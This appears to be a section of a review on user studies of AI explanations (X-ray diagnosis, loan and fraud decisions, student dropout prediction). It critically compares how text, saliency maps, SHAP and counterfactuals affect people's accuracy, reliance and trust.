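Accuracy alone isn't enough either, because an officer who blindly followed all the advice would make 80 correct decisions, more than any of the three groups. Studies should report agreement or switching separately for right and wrong advice, along with the score for always following the system.

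### "Fool Me Once?": right and wrong advice on X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person judged 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions. For every image, the system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw this advice alone, with a saliency map (a heatmap of the regions that influenced the model), with a written explanation, or with both. They then said whether the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present. They gave no answer before seeing the advice, so the study measures agreement and accuracy but not how often people changed their answers.

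Three radiologists had rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. This is different from correctness as a match with what drives the model, because a text can describe an X-ray accurately and still not reflect how the model reached its output. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a better and a worse half and named the four possible combinations:

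| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically worse explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| Clinically better explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, people shown only text were 7.3 points less accurate than those shown text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those shown only a map. Text was most harmful when it was clinically sound but accompanied wrong advice. It then made people 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation.

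The same tendency helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with maps, and 5.7 points higher than with text and maps together. Overall, people agreed with the advice 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Like the text in the invented example, the text explanations made people follow the advice more often without making them more accurate.

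The combination of text and map did best in the "revealing" and "convincing" cases, where the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. These are the estimated accuracies, three of them calculated from the published differences:

| No explanation | Map | Text | Text and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.3% | 79.1% | 76.5% | 83.6% |

When the explanation and the advice didn't match, explanations tended to reduce accuracy, by 4.9 points for maps and 3.9 points for the combination (p = 0.06).

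Kayser and colleagues call the combination the most useful type of explanation, but this is true only when the quality of the explanation matches the correctness of the advice, and a doctor can't know when that is. The researchers also selected images so that explanations of every quality were about equally common. In a hospital, good explanations might accompany right advice much more often, and then the combination could be an improvement. Developers would need to measure how often this happens before relying on the combination.

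Participants' preferences would have led to a different choice. They gave text the best average rank (1.85, where 1 is best), ahead of the combination (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and maps (3.11). They also judged the system with maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the model and its accuracy were the same.

The study tested explanations of an image model, so it is better evidence about representation than about explainers for tabular data, such as SHAP or Anchors. The comparison of representations is also confounded by content, because the maps showed where to look, while the texts also described the size and certainty of what was there.

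### When all the advice is right

*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) compared text, audio and graphical explanations. The 375 participants each rated the credibility of four online claims from 1 to 100, and a rating counted as correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale. One group worked without the system, while the others saw or heard its assessment, including the probability that the claim was true and the number of articles for and against it.

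| Condition | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| No help | 34.1% |
| Graphics | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Graphics and text | 49.6% |
| Graphics and audio | 55.3% |
| Audio | 55.6% |

Participants in every condition except graphics alone scored significantly higher than those who had no help. But the system's assessment was always right, so anyone who copied it would have scored 100%. The study can show which format made people follow the system more, but not whether any format helped them decide when to follow it. The group without help had neither advice nor explanations, so its lower score may have nothing to do with the lack of explanations. Robbemond and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

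The comparison between formats is more useful, since the audio was a spoken version of the text. But the graphics may have carried less information. The text began with the system's verdict, such as "somewhat credible", while the only graphics described are charts of the percentages and articles. A verdict in words would make it easier to choose the right quarter of the scale.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested whether a clinical explanation adds anything to SHAP. In this experiment, 63 surgeons and physicians who had previously prescribed blood products saw the system's result alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Each doctor saw all three versions, in varying order. Average weight of advice rose at each step:

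| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The differences were significant for faculty and residents but not for fellows. The clinical text made doctors more willing to accept the advice. That is good only if the advice was better than their first estimates, which weight of advice doesn't measure. The text was also shown in addition to the SHAP display, so its effect could come from the extra medical content, the change of format, or both.

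### Loan decisions with SHAP, Anchors and DiCE

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, deliberately included wrong advice in a loan task. They assigned each of 288 people to one of six conditions: no advice, advice alone, or advice with a SHAP bar chart, an Anchors rule, three DiCE counterfactuals or three similar applications. After eight practice loans with feedback, participants decided on eight more without feedback. The advice was right for only five of these eight, although they were told the model was 83% accurate.

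The researchers set a strict significance threshold of 0.01 to account for multiple tests, and no explanation type met it for overall accuracy. Counterfactuals (p = 0.015) and SHAP (p = 0.035) came closest.

A later analysis separated right from wrong advice. Judging by the published coefficients, counterfactuals seem to have helped people with the loans on which the system was wrong and made almost no difference to the rest, although Cau and Spano conclude from the analysis that counterfactuals encourage people to follow right advice. With the usual coding, the coefficient for counterfactuals is their effect when the advice is wrong, and adding the interaction gives their effect when it is right. For accuracy, the effect is +0.87 on the log-odds scale with wrong advice and 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 with right advice. An increase of 0.87 would raise a 50% chance of a correct decision to about 70%.

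This would be what an explanation should do, but the evidence is weak because the test included only three loans with wrong advice and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis. The baseline also appears to be the group without advice, which would mean that people did better with wrong advice and counterfactuals than with no advice. Researchers should test this result with many more wrong recommendations before a bank acts on it.

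The system's stated confidence had a stronger effect on agreement. High confidence multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 3.4. Yet in this test, high-confidence advice was right for two of four loans, compared with three of four for low-confidence advice.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

The fraud studies show how much a conclusion can depend on study design, even with the same experts and the same kind of task. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional analysts to accept or decline online purchases that were hard for a fraud model to classify. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's risk score added, and finally with explanations of the score. The explanations came from LIME, Tree SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for tree models, and all listed six features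 in the same format.

In the earlier experiment, the researchers had selected transactions so that half were fraudulent. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated it with the same analysts in a more realistic setting. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass suspicious cases to a senior colleague, and raised the number of transactions to 500 per condition. They also added two controls, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

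Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that the shop lost to wrong decisions. Unlike accuracy, it weights each mistake by how much money it costs. With their settings, approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Declining a legitimate $100 purchase costs $80, because the customer may pay another way or not return.

| | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
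|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

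In the first experiment, the score seemed to make analysts less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made them faster and more accurate, while explanations slowed them down and had no measurable benefit. Real explanations led to no better decisions than random or irrelevant ones.

The two experiments differ more clearly on the effect of the score than on the effect of explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations in the earlier experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran it, report that no explainer differed significantly from the score alone. The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in one experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the other. Since the fraud rate, the options and the sample all changed, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

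Revenue is a better measure than accuracy here. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. If every purchase had the same value, say $100, that analyst would lose 15 × $300 = $4,500 per 100 purchases. The possible revenue, including future purchases by satisfied customers, is 85 × $400 = $34,000, so the analyst would lose 13.2% of it, more than in any condition.

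Both experiments presented the conditions in a fixed order, with data first and explanations last, so practice or boredom could have affected the comparison. In the second experiment, SHAP was the first explainer the analysts saw, which may be why it slowed them down the most. Three analysts are also too few to represent the profession. The second experiment is good evidence that these explanations brought no large benefit to these analysts, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

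However, it does separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score, which some studies of experts have not done. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to an experiment in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP than without either. That result supports the combined system but can't show that SHAP contributed anything.

### Simplified tasks and real decisions

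Forward simulation is easier to run than such experiments, but it may lead researchers to choose the wrong explanation. In a 2020 study, Buçinca and colleagues compared forward-simulation tasks with actual decisions about nutrition. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues' summary, how well people predicted the AI's output with an explanation did not predict how much that explanation would help them decide. Ratings of trust and preference didn't predict performance either.

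The two tasks reward different behaviour when the model is wrong. In the example with 100 loan decisions, an officer who predicted every recommendation would score 100 in forward simulation. If she then followed them all, she would be right only 80 times. To do better, she would have to recognise some of the 20 mistakes, which forward simulation doesn't test.

Rong and colleagues advise designing any simplified task to be close to the intended use, because even slight differences may invalidate the findings.

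### Whether people read the explanations

All these comparisons assume that participants read what they see, as Spillner and colleagues did until they looked at their data. Their participants used tables of grades and personal details to predict whether each of 15 students would finish university or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice, and gave a final answer. Depending on the group, the advice came alone or with feature importance shown as a bar chart, as text or as highlighting in the table.

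In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the option that contradicted the data and the AI. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed this instruction. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation in 44.8% of cases.

The 87% probably overstates the problem, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer already matched the advice and people had little reason to read on. In general, they spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them as on advice that didn't. Those who answered quickly were no less accurate. Accuracy rose from 65.5% for first answers to 72.3% for final ones, compared with 73.3% for always following the AI. A study in which most of the advice confirms what people already think may therefore barely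 test the explanations.

The more useful cases are the ones where the AI disagreed with the first answer. People switched to right advice 48% of the time and to wrong advice 34% of the time. The results for three subgroups show how much this difference can vary:

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
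| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text persuaded people without AI experience almost equally well whether it was right or wrong. The bar chart seems to have done even worse among people with AI experience. However, Spillner and colleagues didn't test these subgroup differences, and some may be due to chance.

They also report that people were 6.5 times as likely to switch with text as without an explanation, and 4.9 times as likely with a bar chart, but these figures are ratios of odds, not probabilities. If 36% of people would switch without an explanation, roughly the baseline in their statistical model, multiplying the odds by 6.5 gives 79%, a little more than twice as many people. This estimate applies to people without AI experience.

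Even this comparison is confounded, because the groups received advice from different systems. The no-explanation and highlighting groups took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers scripted the advice and then derived the feature importance from it. The text and bar-chart groups took part in a later round and saw advice from a trained model, explained with SHAP. The higher switching rates could therefore come partly from the change of system. Comparing text with bar charts is safer, since both were tested in the later round.

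People may also skip explanations at work. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed the SHAP explanations for their rosters, but the study didn't test whether the nurses understood them. A laboratory study that shows everyone an explanation estimates its effect on people who see it. The effect could be much smaller across a whole hospital, where some staff may not look at it.

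### Trust ratings and reliance

Trust ratings and reliance can each change without the other. In the experiment by Robbemond and colleagues, the format changed how closely people followed the system but did not significantly change how much they said they trusted it (p = 0.26). The fraud analysts were sure about 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but their decisions did not improve. They also rated random and irrelevant explanations much lower than real ones, so they noticed the difference in quality but could not use it.

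Higher trust isn't always desirable, and ratings of only plausible warnings, as in the study by Brown and colleagues, can't show whether that trust is deserved.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.194 between explainability and trust. Squaring this gives 0.038, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. The abstract describes the correlation as moderate, but the results section more accurately describes it as weak.

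The correlation also varied widely between studies. Based on the published measure of this variation, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to almost 0.4. Atf and Lewis pooled different systems, explanations and ways of measuring trust, and about two thirds of the studies used questionnaires. Their result therefore can't predict how a particular SHAP chart used in a bank would affect trust, and it is not evidence that people would make better lending decisions.

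The survey by Rong and colleagues shows a similar lack of agreement. Among papers that compared explanations with no explanations or placebo ones, about half found an increase in trust. Results for decisions were also mixed. Explanations that highlight important words improved performance in several text tasks, but other studies found no significant benefit. One study found that explanations helped novices but made experts perform worse.

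Small studies may have missed real effects, so these counts are only a rough guide. The survey also found that ratings and behaviour are often only weakly related. Some people said they trusted a model but didn't follow its suggestions. Rong and colleagues recommend measuring both ratings and behaviour. If the two conflict, a bank that wants fewer bad loans should go by the decisions people made.
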